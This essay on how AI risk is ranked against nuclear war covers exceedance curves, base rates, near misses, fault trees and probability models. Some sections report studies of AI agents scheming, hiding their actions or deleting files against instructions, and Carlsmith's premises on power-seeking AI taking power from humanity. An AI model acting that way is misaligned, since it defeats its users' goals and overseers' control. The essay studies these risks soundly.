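# How AI risk is ranked against nuclear war and other security threats

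## What a ranking of threats has to specify

Governments, researchers and public figures often compare the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) with older threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and terrorism. Some governments publish registers that score national risks by likelihood and impact. Researchers survey experts, or run forecasting tournaments in which people give probabilities for the same list of disasters. Business leaders and politicians say in interviews which threat frightens them most. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison, since they too are a human invention that could kill hundreds of millions of people. AI is hard to compare with them because no AI system has yet caused a disaster of that size. There is little record for nuclear weapons either. Two were dropped on cities in 1945, and none has been used in war since.

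### Why "AI is riskier than nuclear proliferation" is not yet true or false

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. A state can build its first bomb without killing anyone, but proliferation does harm by making a nuclear war, an accident or a theft more likely. It is therefore a driver, meaning a process that raises the chance of harmful events without being one itself. One can estimate the probability that some state builds a bomb by 2035, but we can't infer much from that alone about how many people would die.

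AI is a technology with thousands of uses. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of modern risk analysis, uses "hazard" to mean a source of danger and "risk" to mean the chance that the source does damage. In its example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth is a small one. AI and nuclear weapons are hazards in this sense, so neither can be given a probability until someone names an event that could result from it.

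AI risk covers many possible events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks that researchers commonly discuss: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI systems; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. It traces a chain from hazard to event to consequence for each risk, and each chain would need its own probability. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

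*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead sorts AI risks by cause, into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects on society. It also describes "risk amplifiers", such as races between developers, which make all three more likely and more severe. These amplifiers are the closest AI counterpart to nuclear proliferation. The claim as it stands compares proliferation, which is a driver of nuclear risk, with AI as a whole.

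Real statements can be just as vague. In *'A billion deaths'*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had said of AI, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." Gates was talking about bioterrorism, particularly small groups using AI to make a pathogen worse than smallpox. He also said that this imminent risk outweighs the longer-term risk of AI systems escaping human control. Someone who cares only about loss of control could use the same sentence to mean a different event, with a different probability and different remedies.

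### Six choices behind a ranking

Choosing the event includes deciding how to count cases that fit two categories. If terrorists design a virus with a chatbot's help, the deaths could count under AI, biology or both. Kaplan and Garrick want mutually exclusive categories, so that no event is listed twice.

A ranking has to state the level of harm as a number, because words like "catastrophic" do not specify one. Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at around 10% of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people today. An event that killed or injured 20 million people and affected no one else would be catastrophic by Chin's definition but not by Grey and Segerie's.

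Next comes the horizon, the period over which the probability runs. If a hazard has a constant chance $q$ of causing the event each year, its chance over $T$ years is

$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

A chance of 1% a year is about 10% over ten years and 53% over seventy-five, so two people who quote "1%" and "50%" may agree completely and just be using different periods. This conversion is less useful for AI, because its capabilities change from year to year and this year's rate is a poor guide to the rate in 2050. A hazard can easily rank low over two years and high over the century.

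A ranking must also specify whose lives it counts. A national government may count only deaths at home, which puts a regional nuclear war on another continent far down its list. Some people also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, so they consider extinction far worse than the eight billion deaths alone.

A ranking has to specify the policies it assumes, because every risk estimate assumes some. According to Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis describes how the future turns out under a particular course of action, including doing nothing. States have spent decades building treaties, inspections and hotlines around nuclear weapons. If an analyst estimates nuclear risk with those safeguards in place, and AI risk on the assumption that nobody acts, the ranking will reflect the difference in safeguards as well as the difference between the threats.

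Finally, a ranking has to specify whether the greater threat is the one more likely to reach the chosen level of harm, the one with the greater expected loss, or the one whose worst case is more severe.

With these choices made, the original claim splits into several. Here are three, all of them assuming that policies stay as they are except where the claim itself varies them:

- By 2100, AI systems are more likely than nuclear weapons to cause an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years.
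- Over the next ten years, the expected number of deaths worldwide from AI-aided attacks and AI accidents is higher than the expected number from nuclear explosions.
- An unrestrained race between AI developers adds more to the probability of such a 10% event by 2050 than the arrival of three new nuclear-armed states would.

The version about the race is closest to the original wording, since it compares a driver with a driver. It is also the hardest to estimate. If $C$ is the event and $D$ the driver, what the driver contributes is

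$$P(C \mid D) - P(C \mid \text{not } D),$$

the probability of the event with the driver minus the probability without it. The comparison therefore takes four probabilities, two for the race and two for proliferation.

A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The claims can be tested only to a limited extent. Observers in 2100 could agree on whether the event had happened, but they would have only one outcome to judge by, and the event's absence would not show that a forecast of 3% was wrong.

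### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answers for each scenario form a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$ of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Analysts commonly summarize the set in one of two ways.

One is expected loss, the sum of probability times harm:

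$$E = \sum_i p_i x_i.$$

The unit of risk depends on the units used for probability and damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the example of euros per year when probability is yearly and damage is measured in money.

The other is the exceedance curve, which gives for each level of harm $x$ the probability of at least that much harm within the horizon:

$$R(x) = P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i:\, x_i \ge x} p_i.$$

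To draw an exceedance curve, one lists the scenarios from mildest to worst and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Statisticians call it the complementary cumulative distribution function, which the National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) treats as the standard name for "the risk curve". Where the harm is deaths, engineers call it an FN curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains that they often plot it on logarithmic scales to fit a wide range of scenarios on one page. The best-known early examples come from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which plotted air crashes, dam failures and other man-made accidents on a single chart. The area under the exceedance curve is the expected loss.

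The area can hide a great deal, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that two hazards have these probabilities over the same horizon.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 million deaths | 5% | 0.5% |
| Probability of 100 million deaths | 1% | 0.2% |
| Probability of 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.01% |
| Probability of at least 1 million deaths | 6% | 0.71% |
| Probability of at least 100 million deaths | 1% | 0.21% |
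| Probability of at least 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths | 1,050,000 | 1,005,000 |

Suppose hazard A is more likely than hazard B to kill a million people, or even a hundred million, but B is more likely at some higher death toll and is the only one that could kill everyone. A planner who worries about disasters of a million deaths would rank A as riskier, while one who worries about extinction would choose B. Forecasts from a 2022 tournament showed a similar reversal between nuclear weapons and AI.

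The two hazards have almost the same expected loss, and their order depends on B's chance of killing everyone, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance is 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, B's expected deaths rise to about 1.8 million, well above the other hazard's.

Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as the same thing. In their view the risk is the curve, and two curves of different shape are "not linearly comparable". They do allow a way round this. One can choose a function $U(x)$ for how bad each level of damage is, and average it over the curve:

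$$\bar{U} = -\int U(x)\,\frac{dR}{dx}\,dx.$$

Setting $U(x) = x$ gives the expected loss. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths would make $U$ rise steeply for the largest losses, and hazard B would then easily rank as the worse threat. They warn that this kind of weighting loses a great deal of information. Still, anyone who has to rank two crossing curves needs some such weighting, and an analyst who ranks by expected loss has already chosen one.

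If the curves for two hazards do not cross, their order does not depend on how levels of harm are weighted. One hazard is then at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of harm, so it ranks first or ties under any measure that counts more harm as worse. This would be the strongest kind of ranking, but it would be hard to establish for AI and nuclear weapons.

### Orders, ratios and degrees of belief

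An ordinal ranking gives only the order of the risks, while a cardinal one also gives the distances between them, such as one risk being three times as large as another. Paté-Cornell (2025) bases this distinction on method. A qualitative assessment ends in words such as "small" or "bigger than" another risk, while a quantitative one computes the probabilities and consequences. An order is enough to decide which threat to discuss first, but dividing a budget in proportion to risk requires ratios. A ratio depends on the measure used, so "AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear weapons" has no meaning without a stated measure. In the table, hazard A is about eight times as risky as B by the chance of at least a million deaths, five times by the chance of at least a hundred million, and 1.04 times by expected deaths.

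The word "probability" also has two meanings. A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens, such as the share of flights that crash. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" only for degrees of belief and use frequencies to set the scale. They imagine a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. An event has probability 0.632 for someone who is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This definition gives a clear meaning to the probability of a one-time event. It also makes risk depend on what the observer knows. If a mailbox holds a rattlesnake, someone who knows this will see more risk in reaching into it than someone who doesn't.

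Probabilities of global nuclear war and of an AI catastrophe are both degrees of belief, since neither event has happened. That does not make them arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure. This is optimistic about real forecasters. Where evidence is thin, they start from different assumptions about how technology and states behave, and the historical record does little to bring their estimates closer.

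Any list of scenarios is incomplete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" for whatever nobody has thought of, and estimate its likelihood from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. That record is useful evidence about a type of machine that has run for decades without much change, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the systems of a few years ago could do much less than those people use now.

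### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known text that mentions AI and nuclear war together is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Bill Gates.

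The sentence does not rank the threats. It specifies a level of harm for AI, extinction, but no time horizon or probability, and "alongside" groups the three threats without ordering them. Someone could sign it whether they thought AI was ten times as dangerous as nuclear war or a tenth as dangerous.

Readers could easily think the statement made a stronger claim than it did. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the technology site Engadget titled its article *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Both phrases suggest that the two risks are similar in size, but the signatories gave no estimate of either. Their signatures are good evidence that many prominent people take extinction from AI seriously, but they don't show whether those people fear it more than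 nuclear war.

### The size of a risk and the next dollar

The statement is also about what to do. Its subject is mitigation, and a ranking of things to do can differ from a ranking of risks. For someone with a dollar or an hour to spend, the relevant quantity is how much expected loss the spending removes:

$$\frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{\text{cost}}.$$

Suppose a billion dollars could cut expected deaths from hazard A in the table by 0.1%, or those from hazard B by 2%. Spending it on A would avert about 1,050 expected deaths and spending it on B would avert about 20,100, although A is the slightly larger risk. Percentages like these depend on how much others have already done and on whether anyone knows a measure that works, and neither can be inferred from the size of the risk. But no program can avert more than the total expected loss, so the size of a very small risk can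 be enough to rule out large spending on it.

Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about safer engineering designs. Before paying extra for one, they would ask what else the money could buy, and they suggest that spending it on automobile safety or drinking water might reduce risk much more. They add that nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable without considering the benefits that come with it. In an October 2026 interview with the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, reported in Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026), Gates called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and potentially more beneficial than nuclear energy. A government deciding whether to slow AI down would need to estimate both the danger and the benefit, and how much of each the slowdown would remove.

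## Historical records and incident counts

The most direct way to estimate the chance of a disaster is to count how often it has happened before. This works well for road crashes, which kill about 1.25 million people a year, so the average person's yearly chance of dying in one is around 1 in 6,000. A figure like this is called a base rate. It measures how often an event has happened in a chosen class of past cases, called the reference class. The count is zero for both nuclear war since 1945 and AI catastrophe, and it is hard to judge how much evidence a count of zero provides about the risk.

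### The nuclear record since 1945

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives four reasons not to use the historical rate, one nuclear war in 72 years, as the annual probability of nuclear war. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nobody could retaliate, so the Second World War is a poor guide to later wars. The probability also changes with politics, and some experts thought it rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013–2015. Several incidents since 1945 might have ended in nuclear war, which suggests a rate above 1 in 72 per year. Finally, if a large nuclear war had happened, many of the people now estimating the rate would not exist.

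Some of these corrections would raise the estimate and others would lower it, so it isn't clear whether 1 in 72 is too high or too low. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) attributes the large uncertainties in this field to the same lack of direct experience and statistical evidence.

### The rule of succession

There is a standard formula for estimating a probability from a record with no events in it, the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. Assume that the event has the same unknown chance $q$ every year, and that before seeing any record one considers every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of $T$ empty years in a row is $(1-q)^T$, so each empty year shifts belief toward small values of $q$. Averaging over the values that remain plausible gives

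$$P(\text{event next year}) = \frac{1}{T+2}, \qquad P(\text{at least one in } n \text{ years}) = \frac{n}{T+n+1}.$$

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Based on that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 (1.2%) chance of nuclear use next year and a 74/156 (47%) chance over the 74 years to 2100. If the record of modern AI starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it covers 4 years without a catastrophe, and the same rule gives a 17% chance of one next year and a 94% chance by 2100.

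AI ranks far higher only because its record is shorter. The calculation uses no information about AI except the length of that record, 4 years, so it would also give the James Webb Space Telescope, which began its scientific work in 2022, a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

Changing the start date or the reference class changes the ranking.

| Event with no occurrence so far | Record starts | Empty years | Next year | By 2100 |
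|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use in war | 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 47% |
| Nuclear use in war | 1955 | 71 | 1.4% | 51% |
| Nuclear war between India and Pakistan | 1998 | 28 | 3.3% | 72% |
| AI catastrophe | 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 51% |
| AI catastrophe | 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 83% |
| AI catastrophe | 2022 | 4 | 17% | 94% |

The 1955 date comes from Hellman, an engineer who applies risk analysis to nuclear deterrence and treats that year as the start of the deterrence era. Hellman notes that a slightly different date would not affect the argument, which is right for nuclear weapons, but the choice of date matters a great deal for AI. The field got its name at a workshop in 1956, and its current approach, large neural networks, took off around 2012. Counting from 1956 makes AI and nuclear weapons look about equally dangerous.

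A deeper problem is that the rule's estimates can contradict each other, as the India–Pakistan row shows. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the record is short and the rule gives a 72% chance of nuclear war between them by 2100. But such a war can't be more likely than nuclear war in general, which the rule puts at 47%. Both figures follow from the formula. They conflict because the formula assumes that each event had a 50% chance in its first year, which can't be true of a broad class and of every narrower class inside it.

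After 81 years of data, the starting assumption matters somewhat less, but it still affects the nuclear estimate. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more initial weight on values of $q$ near 0 and 1, halves the nuclear figure for next year to 0.6%. It also lowers the AI figure to 10%, which is still above the nuclear one.

The rule also does not account for severity. It gives the same 47% to a nuclear war that kills a hundred thousand people and one that kills a billion, because neither has happened since 1945. An exceedance curve drawn this way would be flat beyond the worst event on record, but most of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons is about events worse than that.

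### Near misses

Nuclear analysts can draw on a record of false alarms, crises and threats. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents and sort them into 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start. In 1979 a technician at the North American air defense command loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a live computer. In 1995 Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like an incoming missile. The list is fuller for the United States than for other countries because American records are more open, but even those have large gaps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) note in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that little public data exists on how often attack warnings led American officers to convene emergency conferences.

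Analysts disagree about how to interpret the list. In a 2014 report for Chatham House, a London think tank, Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued that individuals had prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. On this view, the world has been lucky. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais replied in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. In his view, false alarms are common in any warning system, and the safeguards worked as intended because someone checked and stood down each time.

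The facts of single cases are often too uncertain to show how close an incident came to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to ready it for launch, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In other accounts, Arkhipov only helped calm the captain, who never came close to firing.

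A count of near misses isn't enough to determine the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose each of 60 incidents had the same independent chance of becoming a nuclear war. If that chance were 10%, the probability of avoiding war in all 60 would be $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%, so the absence of a nuclear war is strong evidence against a figure that high. If the chance were 1%, the probability would be 55%, and if it were 0.1%, the probability would be 94%. The record is consistent with both of these lower figures, but they imply yearly risks that differ by a factor of ten.

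Applying the rule of succession to incidents instead of years barely changes the estimate. It gives 1/62 per incident, or about 1.3% a year at 60 incidents in 72 years. The list becomes informative only when someone judges how close each incident came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues decline to do this because experts disagree. Analysts who build fault trees from such incidents have to make those judgments themselves.

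*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) considers crises, accidents and conventional wars as routes to nuclear war, and puts the expected probability of such a war over the preceding 66 years above 50%. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1% a year. The agreement with the rule of succession offers limited reassurance, since Lundgren's figure also depends on how dangerous one judges the incidents to have been.

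### What AI incident counts measure

AI has plenty of small incidents, and several organizations count them. The totals differ by a factor of ten because the definitions do.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, indexes "harms or near harms" from deployed AI systems. Its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new entries for May to July, up from 108 in the February roundup and 109 in the May roundup. By mid-November, the database had added about 210 more.

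Atherton warns against reading the groupings as rates of harm, even though they appear to show acceleration. The summer batch contains a cluster of fake political videos from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there for older reports. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025), so old totals change. Atherton told TIME that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny, and that reported cases are only a fraction of the harm people experience.

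Each entry counts once, however much harm it caused. The summer entries include a scam that used a fake picture of a lost puppy to extract a vet's fee, and an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. Because the total gives both the same weight, it can't be used to calculate expected loss.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects cases from the news and had about 18,935 in November 2026. It includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, but applies the term loosely. One recent entry is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen even while the total rises.

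The count most relevant to loss of control comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected screenshots and shared chat links that people had posted on X. They looked for AI systems pursuing goals their users did not want, hiding what they were doing, or both. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. They scored each report out of nine and counted only those with at least five points.

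Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This is decent evidence that increased discussion doesn't fully explain the growth in incidents. AI systems may not have become more likely to misbehave, though, because people were also giving them more work, and nobody knows the number of incidents per task.

The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory found over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) reported a total above 1,600 for the year. Most reports came from software developers, and the observatory counts a case only if someone notices it and posts about it. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to a September 2026 Axios report quoted in Parekh's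 newsletter.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

The frequency of small events can sometimes predict the frequency of large ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so seismologists can use years of small tremors to estimate how often a large quake will occur. This works because the same process produces both, and because records of earthquakes of many sizes show the pattern.

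Counts of minor accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of a major one. In 1931 the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury, and many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. The injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, and an independent panel found that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

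Most entries in the AI databases resemble the slips and falls. A thousand more voice-cloning scams would not make an engineered pandemic noticeably more likely. The observatory's incidents are better candidates for early signs of catastrophe, because an agent that deletes files against instructions and an agent that escapes human control could share a cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviors they found precursors for this reason. But an agent would also need much greater capability and access to cause mass death, and a count of lost files doesn't measure either.

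The absence of a catastrophe among the 698 incidents is also weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. When an outcome occurs in none of $n$ cases, statisticians commonly take $3/n$ as a 95% upper limit on its rate. Here the limit is about 0.4%, which at 300 incidents a month would still allow about 15 catastrophes a year. The record has no large AI incidents, so no one can yet directly test the link between small and large ones.

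### Heavy tails and the average war

War is the closest subject with data on events of many sizes. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson counted deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, and found that the largest were much rarer than the small ones but accounted for most of the deaths. The two world wars made up around 60% of all deaths on his list, which began in 1820. An analyst who predicted future deaths from the list's average up to 1913 would have badly underestimated them.

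Statisticians say that such data have a heavy tail. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that above about 7,000 battle deaths their sizes fit a power law,

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-a}, \qquad a \approx 0.53.$$

With this exponent, wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common, so each tenfold increase in size adds more expected deaths than the one before.

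When $a$ is 1 or less, the formula has no finite mean. The average of a sample of wars doesn't settle on a value as the sample grows, because eventually a new war is larger than all the earlier ones combined. At $a = 0.53$, a sample ten times as large will typically have an average about eight times as high.

A war can't kill more people than exist, so the true mean death toll is finite. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb built this limit into their analysis of two thousand years of conflicts, *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They found that for the largest conflicts, the true mean was considerably higher than the average in the historical record. Such an estimate depends largely on wars bigger than any that have happened.

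The same data bear on the long peace among great powers since 1945, which the psychologist Steven Pinker and others see as a real decline in violence. Clauset found that a period this quiet could easily occur by chance, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Clauset also extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths and estimated a median wait of 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 to over 11,000. The median implies a roughly 4% chance of such a war by 2100, far below the 47% that the rule of succession gives for any nuclear use. The estimate again depends on the choice of reference class, because it assumes that a nuclear war would fit a curve based mostly on wars fought with rifles and artillery.

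If losses from AI have a tail like this, the average harm in an incident database is almost useless for estimating expected loss. Nobody can estimate the exponent for AI, because the recorded harms are all at the small end of the distribution.

### What survivors can observe

Extinction raises a further difficulty, since nobody could ever find one in their own past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that this biases estimates from the historical record. Let $P$ be the chance that a certain catastrophe struck during some past period and $Q$ the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people at the end, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

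$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If the chance of a catastrophe, $P$, is 50% and the chance of surviving it, $Q$, is 90%, then 47% of surviving histories contain the catastrophe, and the record is nearly accurate. If $Q$ is 10%, only 9% of them contain it. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, no surviving history contains it, however likely it was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). An older example from the philosopher John Leslie illustrates one reason to reject it. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed being dead, yet has excellent reason to think that they meant to miss. Similarly, a world with a 10% yearly chance of extinction would have had about a 0.02% chance of lasting 81 years, so human survival is evidence against a chance that high. Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that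 nobody would exist to ask the question in the worlds that ended, so survival should be treated as a background assumption and not as evidence. Philosophers have not settled the underlying question of whether one's own existence can be evidence.

The Moon's craters provide a record of asteroid impacts that does not depend on anyone on Earth having survived them, so researchers can use it to avoid survivorship bias when estimating impact risk. No similar record exists for nuclear war or AI.

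The anthropic shadow probably has little effect on nuclear estimates. A regional nuclear war would leave most of humanity alive to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence on either view. An AI takeover that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so the shadow would apply fully. But four years of modern AI would provide little evidence about the risk of such a takeover, even if Thomas is right.

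## Models that build a probability from causes

When analysts have no past cases of a disaster to count, they can break it into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. For example, no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war, but analysts can count the false alarms that have occurred. Engineers have worked this way since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which also produced the early risk curves for man-made accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of the two main tools, fault trees and event trees.

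### A small tree for nuclear war by false alarm

A fault tree begins with the disaster, which engineers call the top event, and works backward to its causes. Two kinds of gate connect the causes. At an AND gate every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, and if the causes are independent the probability is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

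Suppose, with invented figures, that in any year radar has a 10% chance of producing a serious false alarm, satellites have a 10% chance, and human error has a 5% chance. The OR gate gives $1-0.9\times0.9\times0.95$, or about 23%. For a war to follow, the checks must also fail to expose the alarm in time (5%), and a leader must then order a launch (2%). The AND gate gives

$$0.23\times0.05\times0.02=0.00023,$$

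which is about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 1.7% by 2100.

An event tree works forward from the alarm, in the opposite direction to a fault tree, and branches at each later point. This one ends with the alarm being exposed as false, a leader waiting, or a launch. The launch can branch again into a single missile, a limited exchange and an all-out war, each with its own death toll. Each end point is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and together they give an exceedance curve, whereas a fault tree gives only the probability of its top event.

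Multiplying 5% by 2% assumes the two failures are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose the world is in crisis 10% of the time and false alarms are equally common in crisis and calm.

| | Calm | Crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks fail to expose the alarm | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Leader then launches | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The average chance of each failure is the same as before, but both are now more likely during a crisis. The chance of both is $0.1\times0.32\times0.20$, or 0.64%, compared with 0.1% from the simple product. The yearly risk rises to about 1 in 680, and the risk by 2100 to about 10%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 model of accidental war between the United States and Russia therefore includes the chance of a crisis as a separate input.

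Near-miss catalogues can supply rates for the alarms, but the chance that a leader would launch remains largely a judgment.

### What American officials use instead

In 2019 the US Congress ordered a study of how the government analyzes the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies carried it out in two phases. For the second phase, reported in 2024, their committee held classified meetings over seven months and asked agencies which methods they used and how the results shaped policy.

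The committee found many analyses of narrow questions, such as a particular vulnerability or budget choice, but few of the overall risk of either nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Officials commonly relied on what the committee calls intelligence-informed leadership judgment, in which senior people read the intelligence and decide. Others planned around a worst case or a most likely case, which leaves out other possible scenarios.

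Leaders' judgment of the probability of nuclear war has a specific weakness. American intelligence agencies assess foreign adversaries but, for longstanding reasons of oversight, do not analyze how those adversaries interact with American plans. The probability depends heavily on that interaction, since each side's alerts and deployments affect what the other does.

Formal probability models are more visible in work on nuclear terrorism than in work on nuclear war. The National Academies' list of methods, which is not exhaustive, includes probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear terrorism by both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. For nuclear war, the list consists largely of intelligence assessments, war games and studies of how an adversary weighs its options. Ranking AI against nuclear war therefore means comparing it with a risk that the US government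 has rarely tried to calculate as a whole.

### From Carlsmith's premises to bands of probability

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who first circulated the paper in 2021, split the risk by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

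| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
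| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% in 2022. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so someone filling in the table today might treat the first two premises as nearly certain. Multiplying the other four would then give about 10%.

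All six inputs are one person's judgment. Reviewers who assessed the same premises reached totals from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Splitting the estimate into premises helped show where they disagreed but did little to narrow the disagreement.

Later work borrowed more from engineering. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why AI lacks the component failure rates that engineers usually use. An analyst can combine the known failure rates of an electricity grid's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never listed.

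Their framework therefore uses bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. An assessor traces a path from some feature of the AI system to a harm in society, picks a likelihood band and a severity band, and writes down the assumptions. The suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse to rank two risks within a factor of ten of each other.

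### Dollar estimates for AI-assisted crime

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to produce actual figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a scenario and estimate its harm without AI. They then estimate how much an AI system with a given test score would add. For a cyberattack, the yearly harm is

$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

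The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The baseline figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. To connect AI ability to crime, the researchers used scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each level of skill would affect one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, an AI model playing five different experts supplied the estimates.

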